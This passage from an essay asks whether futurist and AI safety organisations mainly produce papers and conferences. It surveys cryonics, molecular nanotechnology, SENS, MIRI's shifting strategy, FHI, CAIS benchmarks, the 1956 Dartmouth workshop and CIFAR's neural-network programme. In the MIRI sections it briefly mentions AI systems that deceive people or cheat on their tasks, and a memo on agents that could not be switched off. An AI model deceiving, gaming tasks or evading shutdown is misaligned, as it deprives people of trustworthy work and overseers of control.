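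McIntyre co-founded Nectome, a start-up that offered to embalm customers' brains for $10,000 (Mukherjee, 2018, *Brainstorm Health*). The foundation said at the time that it did not support offering any method to patients, because one laboratory success was not enough.

Nobody has vitrified and revived a whole mammal. Results with small pieces of tissue are encouraging. Kent reported that up to seven of nine slices of brain tissue showed nearly normal electrical activity after vitrification at 21st Century Medicine. But an adult human body has more than twenty times the volume of the largest bag in the Minnesota study, and a revived patient would also need a cure for whatever caused their death. In 1997 the Life Extension Foundation aimed to perfect whole-body suspended animation by 2020. In a story Kent wrote for its members in 2005, the date was 2030.

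### Molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics supporters needed some way to repair frozen patients, and many hoped that nanotechnology would provide it. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described an assembler, a tiny machine that would build objects by putting molecules exactly where a design required them. Living cells already contain a similar machine, the ribosome, which makes proteins by joining amino acids in the order set by genetic instructions.

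Drexler's version would work with a much wider range of materials. A tiny arm would pick up a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot and press it into place, so that a bond formed only there. The arm would repeat this millions of times. An assembler could also build another, and twenty rounds of copying would turn one into about a million. Assemblers would lead to cheap goods, powerful computers, machines that repair cells and some frightening weapons. Drexler worked out the physics in a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

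The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, promoted the idea through meetings and prizes. Its conferences began in 1989 and brought in scientists from neighbouring fields, including Fahy. Foresight Institute's *Cryopreservation of Large Biological Systems* is his abstract on vitrifying large organs. Since 1993 the institute has awarded Feynman Prizes for work on atomically precise construction. Two winners later shared Nobel Prizes in chemistry, Fraser Stoddart for molecular machines and David Baker for protein design. Foresight recognised them early, but universities and governments had already paid for the research it rewarded. Nobody has claimed the $250,000 that supporters also offered to whoever first built both a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale adding device.

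One of these supporters, the software entrepreneur James Von Ehr, founded Zyvex in 1997 to build an assembler, the machine Drexler had proposed. Nobody has built one, but Zyvex sold laboratory instruments and strong composite materials, and one of its successor companies makes tools for patterning silicon atom by atom.

The leading critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are spherical carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections to assemblers. The first was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so controlling it would take several mechanical "fingers", which would not all fit at that scale. The second was that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they should.

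Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. The arm he proposed would hold a whole reactive molecule, much as an enzyme holds the molecules it joins. In an exchange of letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley argued that enzymes generally work in water, so a machine based on them could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that assemblers would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would position the reacting molecules mechanically. Smalley thought this ignored real chemistry, and ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

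Smalley's objection about fingers didn't apply to the design Drexler had proposed, but that did not show that an assembler would work. In 1999, researchers at Cornell used a microscope tip to pick up a single molecule and bond it to an iron atom. Making millions of bonds quickly, with few mistakes and in many materials, is far harder, and Drexler had only calculations to support his claim that a machine could do it.

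In 2006 the US National Research Council gave Congress the independent opinion it had requested on molecular manufacturing, as part of *A Matter of Size*, a review of federal nanotechnology. The committee found that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become, or which research path would lead to them. It did not call the technology impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. A British research council funded some of this testing in 2008, with a grant to the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty to try out proposals for building diamond with a microscope tip. His group learned to flip individual pairs of silicon atoms, but it did not build diamond.

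Most public money went to other kinds of nanotechnology. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main American programme, has spent more than $40 billion since 2001. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone, then a scientist at MIT, says that Drexler's vision seems to have inspired the programme, but that fears of runaway "nano-bots" helped to push it towards safer subjects. He says it mainly paid for small advances in chemistry and materials, such as new kinds of nanoparticle. This kind of research has produced useful sunscreens, coatings and drug-delivery particles, but these are not steps towards an assembler.

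Marblestone also thought the basic tools for molecular manufacturing did not exist when the programme took shape. He saw no physical law against the idea, and expected DNA and protein engineering to offer the best route. Scientists can now design proteins to order, but as of 2026 there is still no general-purpose assembler.

### Life extension

Most research on ageing tries to slow it down. The British researcher Aubrey de Grey proposed to let ageing happen and repair the damage every so often, much as a mechanic keeps an old car running. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), lists seven kinds of damage:

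- cells that die without being replaced
- cells that multiply out of control, as in cancer
- worn-out cells that refuse to die
- mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy
- waste that builds up inside cells
- waste that builds up between cells
- chemical links that stiffen tissue.

Each type of damage has its own proposed repair. For mitochondria, the plan is to put spare copies of their vulnerable genes in the cell's nucleus, where DNA is better protected. De Grey thought the first treatments could be imperfect, because if they gave a patient twenty more healthy years, better ones might arrive in time to add another twenty.

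De Grey pursued this through the Methuselah Foundation and then, from 2009, the SENS Research Foundation. Peter Thiel, also MIRI's lead donor, was an important backer. Fortune (2016) says Thiel gave de Grey $3.5 million "to start" the Methuselah Foundation, but it already existed when Thiel made his pledge in 2006, since de Grey had presented an award as its chair in 2004. Life Extension Magazine (2015) also lists Thiel as a donor to the SENS Research Foundation. De Grey gave about $13 million he had inherited, and cryptocurrency holders gave more than $20 million in 2021.

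In *EMBO Reports* in 2005, 28 outside researchers, most of them specialists in ageing, wrote that de Grey's plan "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community". They said that some of its parts were reasonable research topics, but that none had lengthened the life of any organism, and de Grey proposed to make all of them work together in people within decades. They also worried that such promises would damage a field that had only recently become respectable. De Grey replied that they were judging an engineering project as if it were basic science.

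MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and the Methuselah Foundation held a contest to settle the matter, offering $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was so wrong that it did not deserve learned debate. The five judges included the geneticist Craig Venter and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly chief technology officer of Microsoft. In 2006 they decided that no entry had met that standard. They did not endorse SENS either, and Myhrvold described it as a set of mostly untested ideas that people were free to find intriguing or to doubt. De Grey's supporters sometimes treat the result as a victory, but the contest put the burden of proof on the critics, and their failure to meet it did not show that SENS was likely to succeed.

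The foundation's laboratory later produced some respectable science. In 2016 it got two mitochondrial genes to work from the nucleus of human cells that lacked a working copy of one of them, and later did the same with one gene in mice. The foundation also funded chemists at Yale who made glucosepane, one of the substances that stiffen old tissue, so that others could look for drugs to break it down. Several companies came out of its projects. One, Cyclarity Therapeutics, has begun human trials of a drug meant to remove a toxic form of cholesterol from arteries. No SENS treatment has yet reached patients outside trials.

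Treatments for ageing can be tested faster in mice than in people, and most of the successes in mice have come from elsewhere. The Methuselah Foundation gave its first rejuvenation award in November 2004 to Stephen Spindler of the University of California, Riverside, who had shown that cutting the calories of old mice could extend their maximum lifespan. The Life Extension Foundation, another part of the movement, had paid for that research, but calorie restriction was a rival to de Grey's approach of repairing damage. In 2009 a publicly funded programme found that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when started in late middle age. De Grey began his own large trial of combined treatments in 2023, hoping to add a year to the lives of middle-aged mice. Nobody has yet reported a combination that does so.

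One item on de Grey's list, clearing worn-out cells, did become popular. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic showed in 2011 that it could delay some signs of ageing in mice, and several companies tried to develop drugs to do it. De Grey showed good judgement in proposing the idea years earlier, but the Mayo group had its own reasons for trying it, and the first of these drugs to reach a sizeable human trial, for arthritis of the knee, failed in 2020.

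The SENS Research Foundation removed de Grey in 2021 after allegations of sexual harassment and a claim that he had interfered with the investigation. In 2024 it merged with Lifespan.io, a non-profit known for news, advocacy and crowdfunding, to form the Lifespan Research Institute.

### Bodies that mainly campaigned

Some well-known transhumanist organisations never set out to run laboratories. Humanity+, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, has mainly published declarations and a magazine and held conferences, as it was set up to do.

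The 2045 Initiative is easier to fault because it promised machines. The Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov launched it in 2011 with a timetable that ran from a thought-controlled robot body by about 2020 to a mind living in a hologram by 2045. It held large congresses in Moscow in 2012 and New York in 2013, but it did not produce the robot body. Other groups have made real progress in letting paralysed people control machines with their brains. SENS and 21st Century Medicine also promised far too much, but they paid for experiments whose results other scientists could use even when the original goal was not achieved.

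### Did hostile scientists hold these fields back?

Muehlhauser suggests that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew slowly because their supporters courted the public before doing much technical work and dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists resented the attention the supporters received and shut them out. Cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, changed their society's rules to keep them from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. These details come from a cryonicist, who may be biased. Muehlhauser is "very uncertain" that any of this made much difference, and he admits that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the slow growth.

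Organ banking by vitrification was never as disreputable as cryonics. Fahy published on it from the Red Cross in 1984, received NIH money, and announced the rabbit result at the Society for Cryobiology's annual meeting in 2005. Yet nobody stored a mammal's kidney for months and transplanted it successfully until 2023. If a respectable project with an obvious medical use needed about forty years to reach that point, the technical difficulty alone could explain why nobody has revived a person. Greater acceptance by cryobiologists could not have supplied a method of reviving the dead, though it might have brought organ banking forward by some years.

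Exclusion probably mattered more in nanotechnology, where a large sum of public money was at stake. Muehlhauser says that the National Nanotechnology Initiative sidelined Drexler's ideas after President George W. Bush created it in 2003. But President Clinton had announced the initiative in January 2000, and its first budget was for the 2001 fiscal year. Bush signed a law in December 2003 that made it permanent.

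The correction weakens part of the case, because the programme had already been funding chemistry and materials for more than two years when Drexler and Smalley's letters appeared. Their quarrel therefore cannot have determined what it first funded. But Smalley had been lobbying for the initiative since 1999, and scientists' dislike of Drexler's ideas may have influenced it from the start.

Even a sympathetic programme would have struggled to spend much on assemblers in 2001, because the tools were so poor. But it could have paid for more experiments like Moriarty's, and we would now know more about which parts of Drexler's plan can work. The hostility probably delayed that knowledge more than it delayed the assembler.

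## Are papers and conferences the main products of AI safety organisations?

Cryonics companies and nanotechnology start-ups aimed to make something physical. AI safety organisations mostly set out to produce understanding, so it is less obvious what their donors should expect from them. The mildest form of the complaint about papers and conferences is that they are most of what these organisations produce. A harsher form is that this work displaced something the organisation had promised, as when people hired to solve a problem spend their time publicising it. The most serious is that papers and conferences let an organisation avoid tests it might fail, since a conference, unlike a machine, can succeed even if the ideas behind it are wrong.

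MIRI is a good case for examining all three versions because critics have studied it since at least 2010, it has changed its main product several times, and its leaders have written frankly about what went wrong.

### Karnofsky's complaints

Holden Karnofsky already had doubts when the organisation was still called the Singularity Institute. In a comment on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he argued that projects which expect tangible effects in the short or medium term are more accountable, because events can prove their backers wrong. In his 2012 critique he accused the institute of "resistance to feedback loops". A feedback loop here means regular evidence of whether work is succeeding, such as a shop's sales. The institute's goal might be decades away, so it needed substitutes. Karnofsky suggested that it seek endorsements from more impressive people, or invent something harmless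 that customers would pay for. Its own targets were either trivial, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

The institute's best-known early critic also saw a gap between its goals and its activities. It wanted to build a safe AGI, or to develop a theory that would help others build one, but most of its time seemed to go elsewhere. Core staff wrote posts for the community blog Less Wrong and trained people to think more rationally, while Eliezer Yudkowsky planned popular books. The critic also complained that the institute published too few papers for the number of people it employed.

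The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, which was 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky thought that losing so much of a small budget in this way pointed to a major failure of hiring or financial control. Although a theft has no bearing on whether a theory of AI is right, donors who can't judge the theory may reasonably look at how an organisation handles things they can judge.

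More papers would not have been enough to persuade Karnofsky. He thought there was a greater than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. One reason was that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. He expected something more like Google Maps, which works out a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Companies have since built many AI agents, so the institute was closer to the truth on that point, although its early theory had not anticipated the methods they used.

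### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, accepted most of what Karnofsky wrote about the institute's past competence. He said that in the months since he joined the staff, the institute had gained a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and records of how people spent their working time. Three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts, and it had won court judgments for the return of much of the stolen money. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, though he said it had published very little before then. He also recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

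Muehlhauser did not accept that the staff had drifted from their purpose. A serious research team, he said, would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. The institute had neither, so it had concentrated on attracting both, through the blog, an annual conference and Yudkowsky's surprisingly popular Harry Potter fan fiction. He agreed that quick feedback was valuable where the institute could get it, but he thought that inventing commercial products would be a large distraction.

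Karnofsky answered that an organisation is harder to judge the broader its mission is. If the institute existed to produce a theory of safe goals, donors could set expectations and hold it to them. If it existed to reduce the risk from AI by whatever means looked best, almost any activity would fit, and donors would have to rely on their opinion of the staff. He enjoyed the blog, the fan fiction and the conference, but did not think they justified that much trust in the staff.

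Muehlhauser's defence included one prediction that donors could check: publicity would give way to research once the money and mathematicians arrived.

### From the Summit to the workshop

The institute held its Singularity Summit, the conference where DeepMind's founders met their first investor, every year from 2006 to 2012. It then sold the event to Singularity University, a company that teaches business leaders about new technology, and renamed itself MIRI, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2013 it put less effort into outreach and more into mathematics.

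MIRI still held meetings, but they were now small workshops where mathematicians worked on open problems. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser says Paul Christiano was developing a "probabilistic metamathematics" that had come out of one such workshop in November 2012. A sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences without contradicting itself, so Christiano and his colleagues had the system assign probabilities to its own sentences instead. The system can approximate these probabilities as closely as one likes but never know them exactly, which is enough to avoid the contradiction. MIRI cared about the problem because an AI that redesigned itself would have to reason about how far to trust its own reasoning.

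MIRI's researchers later described a method they called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market for bets on the statements, and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. MIRI's staff were still building on this result in 2020.

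Counting meetings would hide the difference between the 2012 workshop, which was a way of doing research, and the Summit, which was mainly a way of attracting people to it. People disagree about how good the research was. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee called this team's work a "slam dunk" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. Outside experts who reviewed some of the work for Open Philanthropy in 2016 were much less impressed.

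### A failure that outsiders could not inspect

In 2017 MIRI began its most ambitious research programme, a search for a different foundation for AI. AI companies train their systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a vast set of numbers little by little until the system performs well, but nobody fully understands the resulting system. MIRI hoped to find an approach that would make a system's thinking transparent and its goals easier to control. It kept most of this work secret because it feared that publishing might help others build dangerous AI sooner.

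At the end of 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a mistaken theory. The employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser said that what seems to be the same project had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

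MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, its highest annual spending between 2019 and 2024. More than half of that, $4.38 million, came from Open Philanthropy, eight years after Karnofsky had advised donors against giving to the institute. MIRI's review of the year highlights about 20 public write-ups, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents and some blog posts about terminology. That works out to nearly $400,000 per write-up, which is an unfair measure of productivity because MIRI never meant to publish most of its research. However, donors outside the institute had little other evidence for judging the programme.

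The episode is some evidence against the theory that papers are a way of avoiding tests. MIRI's largest admitted failure was in the programme it published least about. Strangers can look for mistakes in a published proof, but only insiders and a few people they trusted could check the secret work. Publication might not have saved the programme, since the problem may have been too hard. MIRI's leaders also abandoned it after about three years and told their donors why, which people bent on avoiding failure would be unlikely to do.

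### MIRI turns to persuasion

MIRI's leaders spent the next two years looking for a better research plan and did not find one they believed in. They concluded that researchers were unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time. Meanwhile, the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public far more willing to discuss extreme risks from AI. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". It wanted governments to agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

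The main product of this period is a popular book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. In 2012 Karnofsky had cited Yudkowsky's plans for popular books as a sign that the institute's activities didn't match its goals. By 2025 a popular book did match its goals, because MIRI had given up on solving the technical problem itself and wanted to persuade people to stop.

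In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service published every day. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) also reports an op-ed calling for a global halt, a series of debates and interviews, and six papers for a workshop at a machine learning conference. MIRI publishes short memos for policymakers. One collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI. Another is about the risk that nobody could switch off an agent that has learned to support itself.

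In line with this change, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, of which $3.2 million was for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Much of the research is about policy, and only a small amount of technical alignment work remains.

Donors have supported the new strategy. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million at the end of 2025, a little over half its target. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor another $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so his gift is some evidence against the fear that donors with ties to AI companies won't fund groups that want to stop AI development.

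The effect of the persuasion is harder to judge. MIRI reports that strangers seem more aware of the danger, that its conversations with policymakers have become more productive, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but it says it is too early to be confident about the book's effect. In the same period, famous AI scientists were giving similar warnings and AI systems were improving quickly, so people had other reasons to become worried.

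Persuasion also gives an organisation fewer chances to discover that it is wrong. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that MIRI's argument had barely changed since 2008, although AI had changed completely. Back then, Yudkowsky expected little from neural networks, the technology behind all of today's leading systems. The MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the choice of technology, because any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe. They compared it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, which everyone knows will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

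The reply is coherent, but it makes the central claim very hard to test before the outcome is known. The employee points to some earlier signs, such as AI systems that deceive people or cheat on their tasks. MIRI deserves credit for warning of such behaviour. But many researchers who think human extinction is unlikely would also expect AI systems to deceive and cheat sometimes, so these cases do little to settle their disagreement with MIRI.

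### The Future of Humanity Institute

While MIRI kept changing what it made, the Future of Humanity Institute mostly produced what university research centres usually do. Muehlhauser conceded in 2012 that the institute published far more than his own organisation and had more credibility with academics. Over its 19 years at Oxford, it produced many journal papers and technical reports, and several widely read books. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the dangers of machines much cleverer than people, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compared AI with other threats to humanity's survival.

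The Future of Humanity Institute also trained people and started other organisations. Its Research Scholars Programme paid people early in their careers to explore large questions before settling on one. Its AI policy group became an independent body, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. A list of publications would omit this, although an organisation that continues after its parent has closed may matter more than further papers.

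The Future of Humanity Institute shut in April 2024, but not because its research had failed. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is the institute's own account, but it does show that a willing donor can't keep a research charity open inside a university that no longer wants it.

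### What other AI safety organisations make

Some current organisations mainly produce trained people. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. For summer 2026 it offered 120 fellows a 12-week, full-time research programme, after which some could stay for another six months. Fellows write papers, but much of a first paper's value is in what its author learns. The number of fellows is a poor measure of MATS's counterfactual impact, because people able and keen enough to win a place might well have entered the field without it, perhaps a year later or with worse guidance.

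The Center for AI Safety is best known for benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. It worked with the company Scale AI to build Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects. Another benchmark, WMDP, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers can use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model.

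Both benchmarks came with a paper, so a count of publications would include them, but other researchers mostly use them as tools. WMDP is closer to the centre's purpose because it deals directly with a danger. The other benchmark, an exam in academic subjects, measures how capable AI has become, and a company can advertise a high score on it.

The centre's best-known publication is a one-sentence statement from 2023 saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures.

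The Center on Long-Term Risk fits the critics' description more closely. *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on the personas that AI models adopt and on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off. The rest of its work is largely building a community of researchers, and it asked for $400,000 to expand in 2026. Such an organisation mostly produces papers and meetings, but this one has never promised donors anything else.

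Anyone counting outputs also depends on what an organisation chooses to disclose. When a reader of MIRI's 2025 appeal asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, a MIRI employee answered that it publishes some of both, but not exhaustively. The employee said that secrecy was not the main reason, and that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many odd things that each had a small chance of working, without having to justify every one. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money.

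The reader was not satisfied, and asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had been great successes. The reader pointed out that other organisations that often change direction still try to answer such questions. The objection seems fair, since an organisation can report on how last year's projects went without giving up its freedom to choose new ones.

### Too much research and too few advocates?

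Other critics think that AI safety donors fund the wrong people. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, has estimated that American AI policy has about three researchers for every advocate. In his view the ratio should be reversed, because a few researchers can supply ideas to many advocates, and even the best ideas need political support to become law. He argues that researchers have already produced perhaps a dozen good proposals, but hardly anybody is turning them into bills that legislators could pass, or lobbying for them.

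He blames the grantmakers' backgrounds. By his count, their teams have about four people with an academic outlook for every one with experience of political advocacy. Those with an academic outlook are better able to see the merits of a research proposal, and they may know the researchers personally. A policy paper can also look successful without changing anything, because colleagues can praise and cite a published paper even when nobody can name the official who was supposed to act on it.

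He was competing for the same donors' money, and the estimates depend on his judgement of who counts as a researcher or an advocate. Donors may also have legal reasons for caution, since American charities can do only limited lobbying. But the gap he describes is probably real, because MIRI noticed it too. Its policy team began with broad questions, such as whether governments could monitor the computing power used to train AI. MIRI now wants the team to write detailed proposals that politicians could use immediately, and to hire people with policy experience.

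When MIRI changed its strategy, Lisa Thiergart, one of its researchers, recorded her dissent from the view that persuasion was scarcer than research skill. She thought MIRI was better at research than at politics, and that government advisers and AI companies needed rigorous technical arguments about the risks more than public appeals. Regulators would need a way to measure whether a system was safe, and nobody had found one. If she was right, a campaign that succeeded too early could leave politicians eager to regulate AI without a reliable way to do it.

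### Papers as a proper product

The simplest defence of AI safety organisations is that research bodies are meant to write papers. Mathematics departments, for example, are not expected to build technology. Papers also let other people check, correct and reuse the work, which was hardly possible with MIRI's secret programme. On this view, an organisation should be judged by whether outsiders have used its papers, not by how many it has published.

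That defence works well for an organisation that promised research, but less well for the early Singularity Institute, which had promised a safe AGI or the theory behind one. It also sets a demanding standard, because many papers are used only by the author's colleagues.

One example is the draft international agreement that the MIRI Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research, and the team explained separately how it had chosen the limits. The draft is finished as research, but it would have the effect MIRI wants only if governments borrowed from it when negotiating a real agreement. So far, MIRI has reported something more modest, that people in governments and think tanks find the team's papers insightful.

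## Can a conference or a paper lead to a new technology?

A policy draft or a workshop can affect technology only through what other people do next. A meeting may give a scattered subject a name that attracts students, bring somebody with an idea together with somebody with money, or make an odd subject respectable enough for a young scientist to risk a career on. Such effects are easy to claim in hindsight, because the founders of almost any successful field will have attended some of the same meetings, but it is harder to work out what they would have done without attending.

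### Dartmouth, 1956

Many histories date artificial intelligence from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The Rockefeller Foundation gave a grant of $7,500 for it, roughly $90,000 in today's money. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, says the grant "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge".

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance in making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems or improve themselves. McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, was even more hopeful in private. Judith Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, quotes him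 as hoping to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956.

McCarthy asked for $13,500 and the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, told him the subject was "difficult to grasp very clearly" and justified only a "modest gamble". Morison had pressed the applicants to invite a wider range of people, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Council thinks he took McCarthy seriously largely because Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, was a co-applicant. The grant mainly paid for the academics, while companies such as IBM and Bell paid for their own researchers.

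The workshop was loosely organised. Grace Solomonoff reconstructs it in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* from the notes of her husband Ray and another participant. It ran for about eight weeks, but only three people stayed throughout, and a typical day's session had between three and eight. They discussed chess, draughts and self-adjusting machines, and one afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary. The group never settled on a joint project. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy attributes this partly to the smaller grant, but mainly to everyone keeping to the research agenda they arrived with. If he is right, the full $13,500 would not have changed much.

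Some of the conversations did lead to technology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came for a few days and presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. They wrote it in their own programming language, and it stored formulas as lists. McCarthy admired the lists, disliked the language, and began to think about adding lists to Fortran, the language IBM was developing. Minsky presented an idea for a program to prove geometry theorems, and Nathaniel Rochester took it back to IBM. A new employee there, Herbert Gelernter, built a list-processing version of Fortran to run the program, with McCarthy as a consultant. McCarthy found that version too limited and proposed Lisp in 1958. Lisp became a leading language of AI research, and the National Research Council traces its influence to much later languages such as Java.

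McCarthy also invented alpha-beta pruning that summer after hearing about a chess program. A chess program looks ahead by considering its own moves and its opponent's replies. With alpha-beta pruning, if the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it drops that move without checking the other replies. This saves a great deal of computing without changing the move it chooses.

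It is unclear how much of this needed a workshop. The Logic Theorist already existed, and the Air Force had paid for almost all of it. McCarthy had spent the previous summer at IBM with Rochester, and he, Minsky and Shannon had worked together before that. They would have kept exchanging ideas, and McCarthy would probably have read about list processing in print. The meeting may have led him to develop Lisp a year or two earlier, or in a different form.

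McCarthy thought the workshop's main result was the idea of AI as a branch of science in its own right. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, similarly concludes that the participants shared a vision but not a theory or a method. McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the grant application, before the foundation had agreed to pay for anything. But few people would have read the application if Morison had rejected it, and the workshop gave the term its first community of users.

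Public money then turned a small community into a large field. IBM's interest had cooled by about 1960. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, opened an office for computing research, which the National Research Council says "radically changed the scale" of AI. An ARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or roughly a hundred times the Rockefeller grant each year. The foundation deserves some credit for its very small early grant, but it did not pay for the research that made AI useful.

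The workshop may also have turned the field away for a while from neural networks, which are the basis of today's leading systems. The proposal listed "neuron nets", simple models of brain cells that learn from examples, as a topic. But Minsky, who had built one as a student, had given them up because he expected more from other methods. Solomonoff argues that the summer contributed to a shift towards programs that manipulate symbols by rule. The computers of 1956 were far too slow to train a useful neural network, so it is hard to say that the shift delayed anything.

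### The Canadian programme that backed neural networks

By the early 2000s most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, but the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) still supported work on them. CIFAR is a charity that brings together scientists from different universities to work on large questions. Geoffrey Hinton had joined its first programme in 1987, soon after moving to Toronto. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng among the early members. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

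CIFAR spent about $10 million on the programme over ten years, most of it taxpayers' money. It also has private donors, but its main supporters include the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec. The national science council also supported Hinton's own research. The programme was therefore a success for field-building (spending meant to enlarge a research community), but philanthropy deserves only a small part of the credit. Private donors could copy the method, since many foundations can afford $1 million a year.

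That sum, spread over researchers in several countries, was too small to run their laboratories but enough to let them meet regularly and train students. The first summer school, in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants. CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists tutorials by Hinton and Bengio on how to train networks with many layers, alongside lectures on how people perceive brightness and what happens when each eye sees a different picture. Students were learning to train such networks five years before most of the field took notice. According to Sandusky, the school and its successors have had more than 2,700 students.

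Most researchers changed their minds in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their network also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers in the United States had assembled, and fast graphics chips that manufacturers had developed for video games, neither of which CIFAR had paid for.

The programme's members may also have received more than their share of the credit. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun jokingly called themselves the "deep learning conspiracy". In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complains that they cite each other heavily and neglect the people who invented important methods. Schmidhuber has an interest in the matter, because he thinks he is one of those people. But his own record is good evidence about what would have happened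 without CIFAR, because his laboratory in Switzerland won image recognition contests in 2011 with similar networks, also running on graphics chips.

Deep learning would therefore probably have arrived without the programme, perhaps only a little later. The programme seems to have had a larger effect on who led the field. It kept a group of researchers in touch while their subject was unfashionable, and gave them students who could act quickly once the chips and data were available. It also gave Canada an unusual concentration of experts, on which the government built a national AI strategy in 2017.

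CIFAR was also patient, first renewing the programme in 2008, before the programme had produced a breakthrough. The programme's page, under its present name, *Learning in Machines & Brains*, also lists renewals in 2014, 2019 and 2025.

### The man who wanted a shield against gravity

A meeting can produce good science without producing the technology its donor wanted. Roger Babson was an American who made his fortune selling business statistics. His sister had drowned when he was a boy, and he blamed gravity. In 1948 he set up the Gravity Research Foundation, which offered prizes of up to $1,000 for short essays on how to build a shield that would block gravity, much as a metal sheet can block radio waves.

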